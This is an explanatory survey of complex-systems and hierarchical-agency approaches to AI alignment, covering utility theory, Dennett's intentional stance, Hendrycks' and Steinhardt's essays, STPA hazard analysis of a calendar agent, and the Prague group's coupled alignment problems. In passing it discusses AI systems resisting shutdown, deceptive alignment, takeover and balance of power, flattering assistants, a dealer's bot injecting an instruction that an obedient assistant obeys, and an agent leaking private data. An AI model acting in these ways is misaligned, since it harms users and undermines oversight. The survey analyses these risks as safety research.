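# Complex-systems and hierarchical-agency approaches to AI alignment

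## Background: the single-agent picture and its alternatives

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to behave well by the standard of someone else's values. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) say these values could be those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Most alignment research is about how to give a single AI system the right goal. A smaller body of work studies what happens when many AI systems, people and organizations interact, and whether a single mind might itself consist of smaller agents with their own goals. This work goes by names such as complex systems and hierarchical agency. Much of it is a reaction to the single-agent view and is hard to follow without knowing that view.

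### One agent with one goal

Call the common view the single-agent picture. It treats the AI as an *expected utility maximizer*. Such an agent has probabilities for what may happen and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. For each act A open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome o by the probability of that outcome given the act, and adds up the products:

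EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The agent then picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
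|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

So the walker takes the umbrella. Suppose the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8. Free hands would still be best and a soaking worst, but taking the umbrella would score 4 and leaving it would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice changes because the gap between carrying an umbrella and having free hands, which used to equal the gap between getting soaked and carrying an umbrella, is now twice as large. That makes it worth risking the rain.

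A designer could rank every outcome exactly as people do and still build a machine that acts wrongly, because it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the general danger in 1960, in a passage that Critch and Krueger reprint. In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsellable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped months ago. The list of *Orthodox Problems* (2025) in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly survey of the field, opens with the same concern on a larger scale, that a small mistake in specifying human values could end in catastrophe. The second problem on the list is that the mistake would be hard to correct afterwards. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because the agent cannot pursue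 the goal once it stops running.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a "preferentist" approach, which uses utility or reward to represent human values, dominates both theory and practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still calls it the dominant technical paradigm. Training methods are part of the evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare answers, a model learns a reward function that would account for their choices, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high reward. The usual link between choices and rewards is the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability that a person picks option c proportional to exp(β × EU(c)). The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For the first walker, the probability of taking the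 umbrella is 73 percent when β = 1 and 50 percent when β = 0.

Researchers use the rule in reverse to infer utilities from choices, but choices alone don't determine the utilities. Reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data are equally consistent with a person who tends to pick whatever they like least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models cannot rule out such interpretations.

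The single-agent picture also shapes how researchers describe failure. A system may behave well in training while holding a different goal (deceptive alignment), or it may learn a goal that diverges from the intended one in new situations (goal misgeneralization). As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, researchers typically describe both as a mismatch between the machine's utility function and ours, which implies that the solution is to make them match.

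The strongest support for the single-agent picture is a theorem from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences obey a few axioms of rationality, some utility function represents them, and the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Alignment researchers have traditionally added the assumption that sufficiently advanced AI will obey the axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this assumption and hold that a rational agent need not obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory (2022) still calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose rationally among means to given ends, but lists four standing challenges, including the problem of goods that can't be compared on a common scale. For anyone interested in groups, it matters more that the theorem puts no condition on what goes on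 inside the agent. A company with many employees would count as a single maximizer if its decisions met the axioms, and so would a mind with competing drives.

### Complex systems, emergence and feedback

A *complex system* has many interacting parts, and its joint behavior cannot be worked out from the parts taken separately. In city traffic, for example, nobody could predict where jams will form from a full description of each car and driver on their own. This is a working definition, and probably nobody has a better one. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, found no concise definition that all disciplines accept, and argue that some of the features scientists most often list are neither necessary nor sufficient.

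In a *complex adaptive system*, the parts also change their behavior in response to their surroundings. For example, when commuters learn to avoid a crowded main road, the side street fills up. The essay *Complex systems are hard to control* gives examples with higher stakes, such as pathogens that evolve resistance to drugs and firms that move abroad to escape a regulation. In both cases, the parts adapt to an intervention that would have worked if their behavior were fixed.

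*Emergence* is the appearance of a pattern or behavior in a whole that none of its parts has alone. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a highway while every car in it moves forwards. Calling a pattern emergent does not explain which interactions produce it. Those interactions are easy to identify in the jam, where each driver brakes a moment after the driver in front, but they are usually much harder to identify for claimed emergent goals or agency.

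A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to its own cause. In a reinforcing loop, the effect strengthens the cause. For example, rising house prices attract buyers who hope for further rises, and their buying pushes prices up again. In a dampening loop, the effect weakens the cause, as when a thermostat turns off the boiler once the room is warm. Most interesting systems contain both kinds, and their behavior depends heavily on which is faster.

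Software already takes part in such loops. Critch and Krueger point to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they trace to the trading algorithms of competing firms. Presumably nobody wanted a crash, and an engineer who checked each algorithm against its owner's wishes might have found nothing wrong. Cases like this make people doubt whether aligning systems one at a time is enough.

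### When a group counts as an agent

Some writers go further and say that a company, a market or a crowd of chatbots can be an agent in its own right. Whether that means anything depends on what an agent is. A common answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) compares several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance calculates the outcome from the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its designer meant it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want, and then expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

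Dennett holds that anything whose behavior this method predicts reliably and in abundance really does have beliefs. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this is true of a thing "whatever its innards".

An obvious objection is that any object could pass this test as a believer. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew it wouldn't move. A thermostat is a slightly better candidate. We can say it believes the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so its "belief" is hardly about rooms at all. If we give it more senses and more things to do, its inner states fit fewer and fewer other environments, until it becomes reasonable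 to say that it has beliefs about this particular room.

Dennett insists that whether the intentional stance succeeds is a plain fact, even though adopting it is a choice. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street but never think of brokers as wanting anything. They would predict each finger movement of a broker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss that countless other movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

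In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a Prague research group on the alignment of complex systems, uses this test to define an agent as a system that has a short and efficient description from the intentional stance. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical account of the cat. The definition doesn't require a brain or a single body, so corporations and social movements can be agents, and so can the people in them. Critch and Krueger take a practical approach to the same question. They count an institution as one stakeholder if it is organized well enough for an AI system to model it as a single human, but they leave open how to tell whether an institution meets that condition.

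The test becomes less reliable as the group becomes less coherent. Dennett grants that when a person holds contradictory beliefs, a predictor may reach no stable verdict, and there may then be no fact about exactly what the person believes. Groups must often be in this condition. So a claim that a group is an agent needs evidence that attributing beliefs and goals to the whole predicts something that a description of the members does not, or makes the same predictions with far less effort.

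Neuroscience offers a different account of agency. *Active inference*, developed by Karl Friston and others, describes the brain as constantly predicting its own sensory input. When prediction and input disagree, the brain can either revise the prediction or move the body until the input matches it. Someone who firmly predicts a cup of tea in their hand reaches for the cup. In this theory, goals are predictions that the brain doesn't revise in response to evidence, such as the prediction of a normal body temperature. Kulveit tells Filan that neuroscientists now mostly accept the theory's account of perception but still argue about its account of action. The theory appeals to people who study agents within agents partly because it already allows one brain to hold several competing models of the same input.

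### Forerunners

The idea that a mind is made of many parts is older than the alignment field. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence arises from large numbers of simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. Minsky called these processes agents, though few of them would count as agents by Dennett's test.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit asked when a group has attitudes of its own. To keep its views consistent, a group must sometimes adopt one that most of its members reject. Suppose three professors agree to hire a candidate if the candidate is good at both teaching and research, and not otherwise. The first thinks the candidate is good at both, the second only at teaching, and the third only at research. A majority of two to one considers the candidate a good teacher, and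 the same majority a good researcher, yet only one professor favors hiring. The committee's majority views are therefore inconsistent, even though each professor's own views are consistent.

Within AI safety, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that very capable AI might arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task, rather than as one agent with one long-term goal. Critch and Krueger (2020) classified work in the field by whether one or many humans delegate to one or many AI systems. They found that most technical work on catastrophic risk had addressed the case of one human and one system, and they doubted that this case would last. Their "multiplicity thesis" holds that once someone can delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will want a share in controlling it, and its makers or their rivals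 will have reasons to copy it.

A disaster can then happen without any single group being to blame. In one of their scenarios, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, a second group publishes an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system finds the algorithm and acquires the ability. No group planned or checked the resulting system.

Critch and Krueger also consider the objection that people might solve the problem of one human and one system first, then coordinate by ordinary political means. The example in its favor is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which came only 14 years after the damage was discovered. Their counterexamples are the flash crash and the First World War, in which military technology advanced faster than the thinking of the people who commanded it. They decline to predict which precedent AI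 will follow, and argue that technical preparation for many humans and many systems is wise either way.

### Two separate claims, and a small field

Two claims recur in this literature, often in the same work. The first is that alignment requires studying groups and feedback, because systems that behave well individually can produce bad results together. The second is that a single mind is itself a group, so "the goal" of an AI, or of the person it serves, may be a simplification or a compromise.

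The claim about groups and the claim about minds are independent. Perfectly unified agents could still crash a market through their interactions, and a mind could have conflicting parts even if it never interacted with another agent. Supporting the claim about groups requires cases in which the interaction causes the damage, while supporting the claim about minds requires cases in which a description of the parts predicts behavior better than one utility function does. Kulveit's group in Prague works on both. Richard Ngo's proposal of coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete, starts from the claim about minds. The two claims are connected by the hope for a scale-free theory, which would describe agents in the same terms at every level, from the parts of a mind to nation-states.

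Few people work on these approaches. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 5 to 10 full-time equivalents for the agenda it calls *Aligning what?*, which covers processes "above and below the level of the individual AI" and whose entry names Ngo and Kulveit among others. The review lists five other agendas with it under the heading "Multi-agent first", on subjects such as game theory for AI agents and the plurality of human values, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 each. The six total between 40 and 65. For the ordinary work of adjusting a model's outputs through training, Arb Research estimates more than 500, "in some sense".

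These are rough numbers. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and looked at work from the year ending in November 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Shallow review* reported that an entry on another agenda listed papers under titles that do not exist. The total of 40 to 65 may well be too high, because Kulveit, Ngo and Critch each appear under both *Aligning what?* and the agenda on theory for aligning multiple AIs.

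## The complex-systems lens in machine-learning safety writing

Two online essays make the general case for treating machine learning as a complex-systems problem. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, is mostly about the people and organizations that build AI, while Jacob Steinhardt's *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) is mostly about the neural networks they build.

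### Accidents without a root cause

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025) explains complex systems by contrasting them with systems like a bicycle or a gas in a box. Engineers can understand a bicycle by studying its parts separately and adding up the results, because each part pushes the next. Averages are enough to give the pressure and temperature of a gas, because its particles move independently enough. Neither method works for an ecosystem, which has far too many parts to trace one by one, and whose parts depend on each other too much for averages to work. Hendrycks and Woodside had already argued that the same is true of deep learning models, the organizations that run them and the AI research community.

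After an accident, older hazard analysis looked for a root cause at the start of a chain of events. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend looking for contributing factors instead, including diffuse ones such as incentives and habits. The textbook's example is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. On one account, workers caused the leak by letting water into some pipes. On another, management had neglected the safety systems and staff training, so an accident would have happened eventually. Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different remedies, and disciplining the workers would have left another accident just as likely.

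Hendrycks and Woodside rank safety culture highest among the contributing factors, following Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised many high-risk industries. Safety culture means how seriously the people in an organization take safety and whether they act on it. In 2022 they thought machine learning's safety culture was poor, since many researchers rolled their eyes at any mention of alignment. They proposed funding, prizes and, above all, well-defined problems that good researchers would find interesting.

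The evidence for this ranking comes from other industries because, as Hendrycks and Woodside concede, nobody can run a randomized trial on the causes of an existential catastrophe, since at most one could be observed. Experts disagree about what to learn from those industries. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are inevitable in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Its opponents point to air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which have low accident rates. Hendrycks reports that the theory's supporters treat near misses at these organizations as proof of luck, while its opponents treat them as proof of good safeguards. The operators there also have decades of experience with technology they understand almost completely. AI developers have neither that experience nor that understanding,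 so copying these organizations' culture may not be enough.

### Spreading the bets

Hendrycks and Woodside also advise the field to work on many fronts at once, even if each researcher specializes. They think of safety as a product of many factors, such as whether a technique works and whether the company that builds the dangerous system uses it, so one weak factor lowers the whole product. If a technique has a 90 percent chance of working and a 10 percent chance of adoption, the chance of a good result is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. Perfecting the technique would raise that to only 10 percent, while doubling the chance of adoption would raise it to 18 percent. Their cautionary example is reinforcement learning, which took up a very large share of early safety research while few people worked on deep learning.

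They support this advice with a comparison to investment. A commenter on the post objected that investors diversify because they dislike variance and will give up some expected return to reduce it, while people who want to prevent a catastrophe care only about its probability. The commenter thinks the field should ask how much each additional researcher adds, and who is good at what.

The commenter is right about variance, but dividing researchers among agendas can also lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose two independent research agendas could each solve the problem, and 100 researchers working on one of them would have a 30 percent chance of success. If 50 researchers would have a 20 percent chance, splitting the group evenly raises the chance that at least one agenda succeeds to 36 percent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If 50 researchers would have only a 10 percent chance, because a half-finished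 solution is nearly worthless, splitting lowers it to 19 percent. The commenter thinks only finished work may well be useful in alignment, but still leans toward a diverse portfolio for the information it produces. Hendrycks and Woodside would add that nobody yet knows which agenda deserves the 100 researchers, and that neglected problems become harder to fix.

### Gall's maxims

Both essays draw on John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, a 1975 book about how systems of all sizes go wrong. One of its maxims is that a complex system that works has usually grown out of a simple one that worked. Others are that systems acquire goals of their own and expand into territory that isn't theirs.

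Hendrycks turns maxims of this kind into five lessons for AI:

- Theory alone can't predict how a complex system will behave, so making AI safe will take some trial and error.
- A system may pursue a subgoal at the expense of the goal it was supposed to serve.
- A system that is safe when small may become unsafe when someone scales it up.
- Developers should still start with small, safe systems and scale them up cautiously.
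- A system that depends on human reliability is unreliable.

The advice to start small is in tension with the warning about scale. Hendrycks cites a study in which models above a certain size suddenly scored much higher on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, while doing worse at what people wanted. Tests on the smaller models would not have revealed this. Hendrycks accepts the point and calls gradual scaling the best option available, but does not promise that it is safe.

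A more serious limit of trial and error is that people learn only from errors they survive. The textbook compares AI testing to clinical trials, but a clinical trial exposes a limited number of volunteers to a drug that can't spread. It isn't obvious that developers can run an equally contained trial of a very capable system whose dangers appear only when it has wide access to the world.

### Hazard analysis, step by step

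The most procedural tool in this tradition is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT based on Leveson's theory of accidents. Leveson holds that safety is a property of the whole system, so harm can result even when every component works as designed. She treats preventing harm as a control problem, in which each level of a system must keep the level below it within safe limits and needs accurate information to do so.

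*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarizes the four steps in the STPA handbook. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers in the system, with the actions each can take and the feedback it receives. Next they ask how each action could be unsafe, and finally they write out scenarios in which that would happen.

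*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. This disclosure happens even though the calendar and email tools both work correctly and the user approved the new time.

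Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so another loss is late news of a change. In the control structure, the user instructs the agent, the agent acts on the calendar and the email system, and the results of its actions come back as feedback. STPA distinguishes four ways in which an action can be unsafe. Applied to the agent's emails, they give hazards like these:

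| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't take it when needed | It moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| The agent takes it when it does harm | The email reveals the medical appointment |
| The timing or order is wrong | The email announces a new time before the agent changes the calendar, and the change then fails |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent emails three of the five people and stops |

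Doshi and colleagues turn the losses into two exact rules. No email may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient, unless the user has cleared it. Every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each person attending. These rules deal with three of the table's four rows. Neither forbids an email sent before the change, so a developer who worked through the whole table would want a third rule.

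The last step is to ask why the agent would break a rule. A likely reason for the leak is that everything the calendar tool returns enters the model's context, where it can influence anything the model writes next. Telling the model to be discreet would lower the risk but not remove it. Doshi and colleagues therefore want separate software to intercept every tool call, block forbidden ones and ask the user only about doubtful cases. They checked the design in Alloy, a language for formal models, by searching every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people when the rules were in place.

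This guarantee is stronger than most AI safety methods offer, but it is narrow. It holds for a formal model of the agent and depends on correct privacy labels. It also doesn't stop the agent from moving the wrong meeting, one of the risks Doshi and colleagues list.

The method has also been useful on larger problems. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to a published scenario about a frontier AI system and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. The main obstacle is the labor it requires. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* proposes using language models to help with the unsafe actions and the scenarios, but this adds a system with hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to this kind of tool and finds hazards such as issuing a report with unresolved validation errors or letting a tampered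 system description steer the analysis. Finding more hazards does not necessarily reduce accidents, so a comparison of similar deployments with and without STPA would be better evidence that the method improves safety.

### Networks that adapt

Steinhardt thinks traditional engineering misses something about neural networks because they are complex adaptive systems, whose weights and layers adapt together. Emergence makes it hard to trace a failure to one component. Feedback can make the system resist an intervention or overreact to it.

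These two properties undermine the reliability, modularity and redundancy that engineers usually depend on. A government can try to make a public message reliable by testing it on many audiences and sending it through many channels, but a counterculture may form in response. Modularity means dividing a system into parts that can't interfere with each other. The United States government has separate branches, yet over time they have adapted to each other and found ways to exceed their original powers. Redundancy means adding backup parts so that a machine keeps working when one fails, but in a complex system the backups also keep unwanted behavior going, as side streets do for traffic.

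Steinhardt then argues that such systems pursue goals that nobody gave them. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, society seemed to have the "goal" of keeping the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, near 1. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. People became less careful when cases fell, which raised the number, and more careful when cases rose, which lowered it again. Many policies therefore achieved surprisingly little.

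The example illustrates feedback better than it illustrates goals. Anyone who knows how people react to case counts can predict that they will offset a new policy, without supposing that society wants anything. By Dennett's test, attributing a goal to society adds little, much as calling a thermostat a believer does.

Steinhardt's more worrying claim is that two goals, self-preservation and growth, are common across many kinds of complex system, from organisms to bureaucracies. This may be because organizations that make no effort to survive tend to disappear, which leaves a biased sample to study. A network in training hasn't gone through that kind of selection, though a population of competing AI products might. Steinhardt also relies on the argument for why a system might resist shutdown, which doesn't depend on selection and also applies to gaining power.

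### Is a network like an economy?

Steinhardt gives two replies to the objection that markets and ecosystems consist of agents that adapt for their own ends, while neurons do not. The first is that agents could form at a level between the neuron and the whole network. Steinhardt compares them to the compulsions of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who produce reasons for giving in to a compulsion and sometimes resist treatment for it. If part of a brain can defend itself in this way, part of an artificial network might too. The second reply is that a deployed model belongs to a larger system that does contain agents, such as users who adapt to its safeguards by looking for prompts that get around them.

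The reply about users is convincing, but it makes the claim about the network's surroundings rather than the network itself. The reply about compulsions is a hypothesis, since the whole person, rather than a part of the brain, may produce the rationalizations. To support the hypothesis in a network, researchers would need to find a group of neurons that acts to preserve a behavior during training meant to remove it. Spare copies of a function wouldn't be enough, since networks often learn those anyway. Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks, and presented them as a forecast.

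The top comment on Steinhardt's essay rejects its core claims. It calls the thesis weakly circular because people partly define complex systems as ones that are hard to understand, which makes it unsurprising that they are hard to control. Hendrycks concedes something close to this in the textbook. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, seemed complex until physicists explained it through pairs of electrons. Complexity may therefore partly reflect our ignorance, and interpretability research could make neural networks less complex in this sense. The essay avoids the circularity only where it names a mechanism that would defeat control even if we understood it, such as drivers filling a new road.

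The commenter also objects that most of the examples describe a single attempt at control, when people can learn from one attempt and try again. The textbook has cases that support each side. Mexico City restricted driving by license plate in 1989, and people bought extra cars, often old and dirty ones, until emissions passed their earlier level. But the smallpox campaign that began in 1967 monitored outbreaks closely and had eradicated the disease by 1980. So persistence can work if early failures are survivable. Hendrycks suggests changing the conditions that a system settles into, as the Dutch did when they built cycle paths that made driving less attractive.

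On modularity, the commenter asks whether the American government would have behaved worse without separate branches. It probably would have, and Steinhardt's example doesn't address this. The commenter's other points are weaker. The commenter notes that GPT-4 wrote parts of the essay and takes this as evidence that such systems are easy to control. But a model that helps with an essay may still behave badly elsewhere. The commenter also argues that deliberate killing has caused far more deaths than accidents have, which matters for priorities but doesn't make complex systems easier to control.

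### Turning the advice into experiments

Steinhardt's advice to developers mostly comes from analogies, so it needs testing on actual AI systems.

Developers should avoid incentives that gradually reward bad behavior and build sharp cliffs instead. A weak dose of antibiotics leaves some bacteria alive to evolve resistance, while a full dose kills them all. Similarly, a model trained under easily fooled evaluators may learn small deceptions and refine them as the evaluators improve, so Steinhardt would use high-quality evaluators from the start. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model under improving evaluators and another under good evaluators throughout, then comparing how often each deceives the same final judge. Good evaluators may not prevent deception forever, since a model might begin to deceive only once it is capable enough to succeed. Doshi and colleagues make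 a related case for cliffs in deployment. A rule that completely blocks an unsafe data flow gives an attacker nothing to improve on. An AI judge that screens tool calls only lowers the attacker's chance of success, and a persistent attacker can adapt to it and needs to succeed only once.

Steinhardt thinks some systems should not exist at all, or only with strong justification, as with engineered viruses in biology. This advice is useful only if people can recognize dangerous designs beforehand. To test this, reviewers could rate agent designs before release, and researchers could later check the ratings against incident reports. Doshi and colleagues suggest generality as one criterion, arguing that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because nobody can state precisely what these agents must never do. They favor agents for specific tasks and would keep agents out of some high-stakes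 settings altogether.

Steinhardt also recommends using diverse models, so that one can catch another's failures. Researchers therefore need to measure how often different models fail on the same inputs. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, collect evidence that failures are often linked. A defect in a foundation model, a general model on which many products are built, can spread to all of those products, and one attack can work against several models with similar architectures. This supports the worry about uniformity, and it also means that ten products from ten companies may be much less diverse than they seem. Steinhardt acknowledges that diversity is also dangerous. Hendrycks (2024) argues in lecture slides that natural selection favors selfish behavior and may come to dominate AI development. If it does, competition among varied AI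 agents would erode human control. Groups of models can also behave differently from their individual members, and researchers have measured tipping points in such groups.

Assessing a reinforcing feedback loop requires measuring how much of an error each cycle passes on. If every generation of models passes on g times the error of the last, the error after n generations is gⁿ times the original. With g = 1.2 it grows about sixfold in ten generations, and with g = 0.8 it falls to about a tenth. Training on the output of earlier models can apparently have either effect. Kolt and colleagues report that it degrades models in some circumstances, yet it was central to the development of reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, so a blanket rule against such loops would be too crude. Steinhardt worries most about loops that rapidly improve a model's capabilities or shift its goals. Kolt and colleagues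 add a concern about using AI models to evaluate the safety of other models. An evaluator that shares a blind spot with the model it evaluates would miss the resulting error every time.

Following Gall's maxim about simple beginnings, Steinhardt argues that developers should train for safety from the start, rather than expect fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, to repair a model that already has bad goals. They should include examples of accepting shutdown early on, and perhaps leave tool use until later. An experiment could test this by giving two models the same safety data, one from the beginning and one only at the end, and seeing which loses its good behavior first under further training. Kolt and colleagues cite a finding that models misaligned in one respect, such as writing insecure code, also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated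 settings. If faults spread this widely, a late repair would have to correct behavior in many settings. But good behavior might spread just as widely, and then a late repair would do more than Steinhardt expects.

The last suggestion is to train models to have limited aims. Developers would teach a model to stop pursuing various goals after a certain point, hoping that it learns restraint in general. Researchers can test this by training restraint on some tasks and checking for it on others. The rules for the calendar agent limit an agent from outside, so they don't depend on what it has learned. This makes them easier to verify, but they cover only the actions that somebody thought to restrict.

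### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to law. They criticize the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, because the harms of a complex system are often hard to foresee. They want regulators to be able to act early and at scale, revise rules as information arrives, and accept a lower standard of evidence when a risk could spread quickly. For example, an interim test result that indicates a dangerous capability might justify stricter safety standards before the final report.

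Kolt and colleagues defend precaution against the usual objection that it gives up a technology's benefits to avoid harms that may never come. They argue that delay can multiply the damage, while the burden of early safeguards usually just adds up. Suppose safeguards impose a burden of one unit a month, and a failure would do one unit of damage today and twice as much with each month of delay. Six months of safeguards impose a burden of 6 units, while six months of delay raise the damage from 1 to 64. If the safeguards would prevent this increase, they are worth having whenever the risk has more than about a 10 percent chance of being real. If the damage instead grew by one unit a month, six months of delay would add only 6 units, and the safeguards would break even only if the risk were certain.

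Most of the case for early action depends on whether the damage compounds, and early data may not settle that. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, since a failure in a closed setting has fewer ways to spread. The same question applies to feedback loops that run through the economy, culture and the state. A regulator can often map connections before anything fails, but the map won't show how fast a failure would spread.

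## The Prague group's claim that alignment problems are coupled

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, the Prague group that Jan Kulveit leads, also starts by mapping connections, but it marks where goals differ. Kulveit founded it at Charles University in 2022 after leaving the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The university and a nonprofit support the group, which belongs to a small interdisciplinary institute whose other staff include statistical physicists, evolutionary biologists and anthropologists. The group has stayed small, and in 2024 Kulveit named four collaborators to Filan, including Tomáš Gavenčiak, who had been there from the start.

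### Boundaries between goals

In its founding announcement, the group calls the boundary between two systems with different goals an *alignment interface*. Such boundaries exist between a person and an AI model, a developer and a company, and a company and a state, and each has its own alignment problem.

Researchers usually study only one boundary. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI with its creators and trust it to deal with politics afterwards. This works if the problems are uncoupled, so that solving one leaves the others about as hard as they were. The group thinks there is a significant chance that the problems interact strongly. In 2022 this was a bet, which the announcement supported with examples rather than data.

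One example is a narrow AI that is good at modelling people and persuading them. Suppose its makers align it perfectly with its customer, so that it argues for whatever the customer wants and has no aims of its own. The group still expects such a system to affect politics and geopolitics strongly. For example, if one party buys the system and gains votes, its rivals have to buy one too. Governments then answer to voters whose opinions depend on who could afford the better persuader, and those governments decide how strictly to regulate AI companies, including the one that sells the system. Better alignment with the customer makes this worse, because a persuader that ignored its instructions would be less useful to a campaign.

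The group's other example is a proposal to develop and govern AI that does not lie. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a lie, and companies and governments would all have reasons to want to make that decision themselves.

A later example, from Kulveit's interview with Filan, is easier to test. A buyer's AI assistant negotiates with a car dealer's bot. Developers train assistants to be helpful and follow instructions, as the buyer wants. But if the dealer's bot announces that this is an amazing deal and the assistant must accept it, an assistant that obeys everyone will buy the car. Following instructions solves the problem at the boundary between buyer and assistant but causes one at the boundary between the assistant and the dealer's bot. The group has built software called InterLab for running such experiments, which need only ordinary paid access to a model.

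The group also finds a boundary inside the user. In its toy model, a person H consists of parts p₁, p₂, …, which share one picture of the world but want different things, and a mechanism Σ, such as voting, that settles their disputes. The designer needs a function f that turns H into an aligned AI, f(H) = A. Suppose one part strongly wants a cigarette, while two others mildly prefer to save money and protect the person's lungs. A vote would go against the cigarette, but a mechanism that weighs strength of desire might favor it. An AI that serves "the person" has to follow one of these mechanisms, and the group complains that people who propose alignment schemes often choose one without mentioning it. A consistent person might also be easier to serve, which would give the AI a reason to make its user more consistent. The group considers this pressure potentially dangerous. It wants a mathematics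 of agents made of other agents to handle such cases.

### A world of many AI services

Drexler's picture of AI as a large collection of services led the group to ask what keeps people safe in an "AI ecosystem", where systems differ in power and specialization and none is strong enough to take over. Safety in such an ecosystem can't come from giving a single dominant system the right values.

Part of Kulveit's answer is a balance of power. The strongest AI would still be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would resist a takeover. As a crude illustration, if one system held 20 percent of all power, others holding just over a quarter of the remaining 80 percent could outweigh it by acting together. But many of the others may be copies of that system or share its flaws, and so may not resist it. Kulveit therefore wants the ecosystem to coordinate to prevent any superintelligent agent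 with unlimited aims from forming, and hopes that mathematics could help, as the theory of nuclear deterrence helped to prevent nuclear war. The comparison is optimistic because AI services are numerous and easy to copy, whereas nuclear powers were few and could roughly count each other's missiles.

The group also asks what such an ecosystem would turn into if nobody steered it. Selection may give services similar traits, whatever their designers intended. For instance, if companies keep the assistants that users return to, assistants from many makers may all come to flatter people.

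The group also raises a stranger possibility, which it calls "molochs". These are patterns that emerge from many interactions, acquire a certain agency and begin to pursue their own goals. They could arise when systems start to cooperate without anyone planning it, or from self-enforcing abstractions, which are ideas that persist because everyone acts on them. A supplier rating could be one such abstraction. Once most purchasing agents choose suppliers by rating, suppliers work to raise their ratings, and an agent that ignores the ratings gets worse deals.

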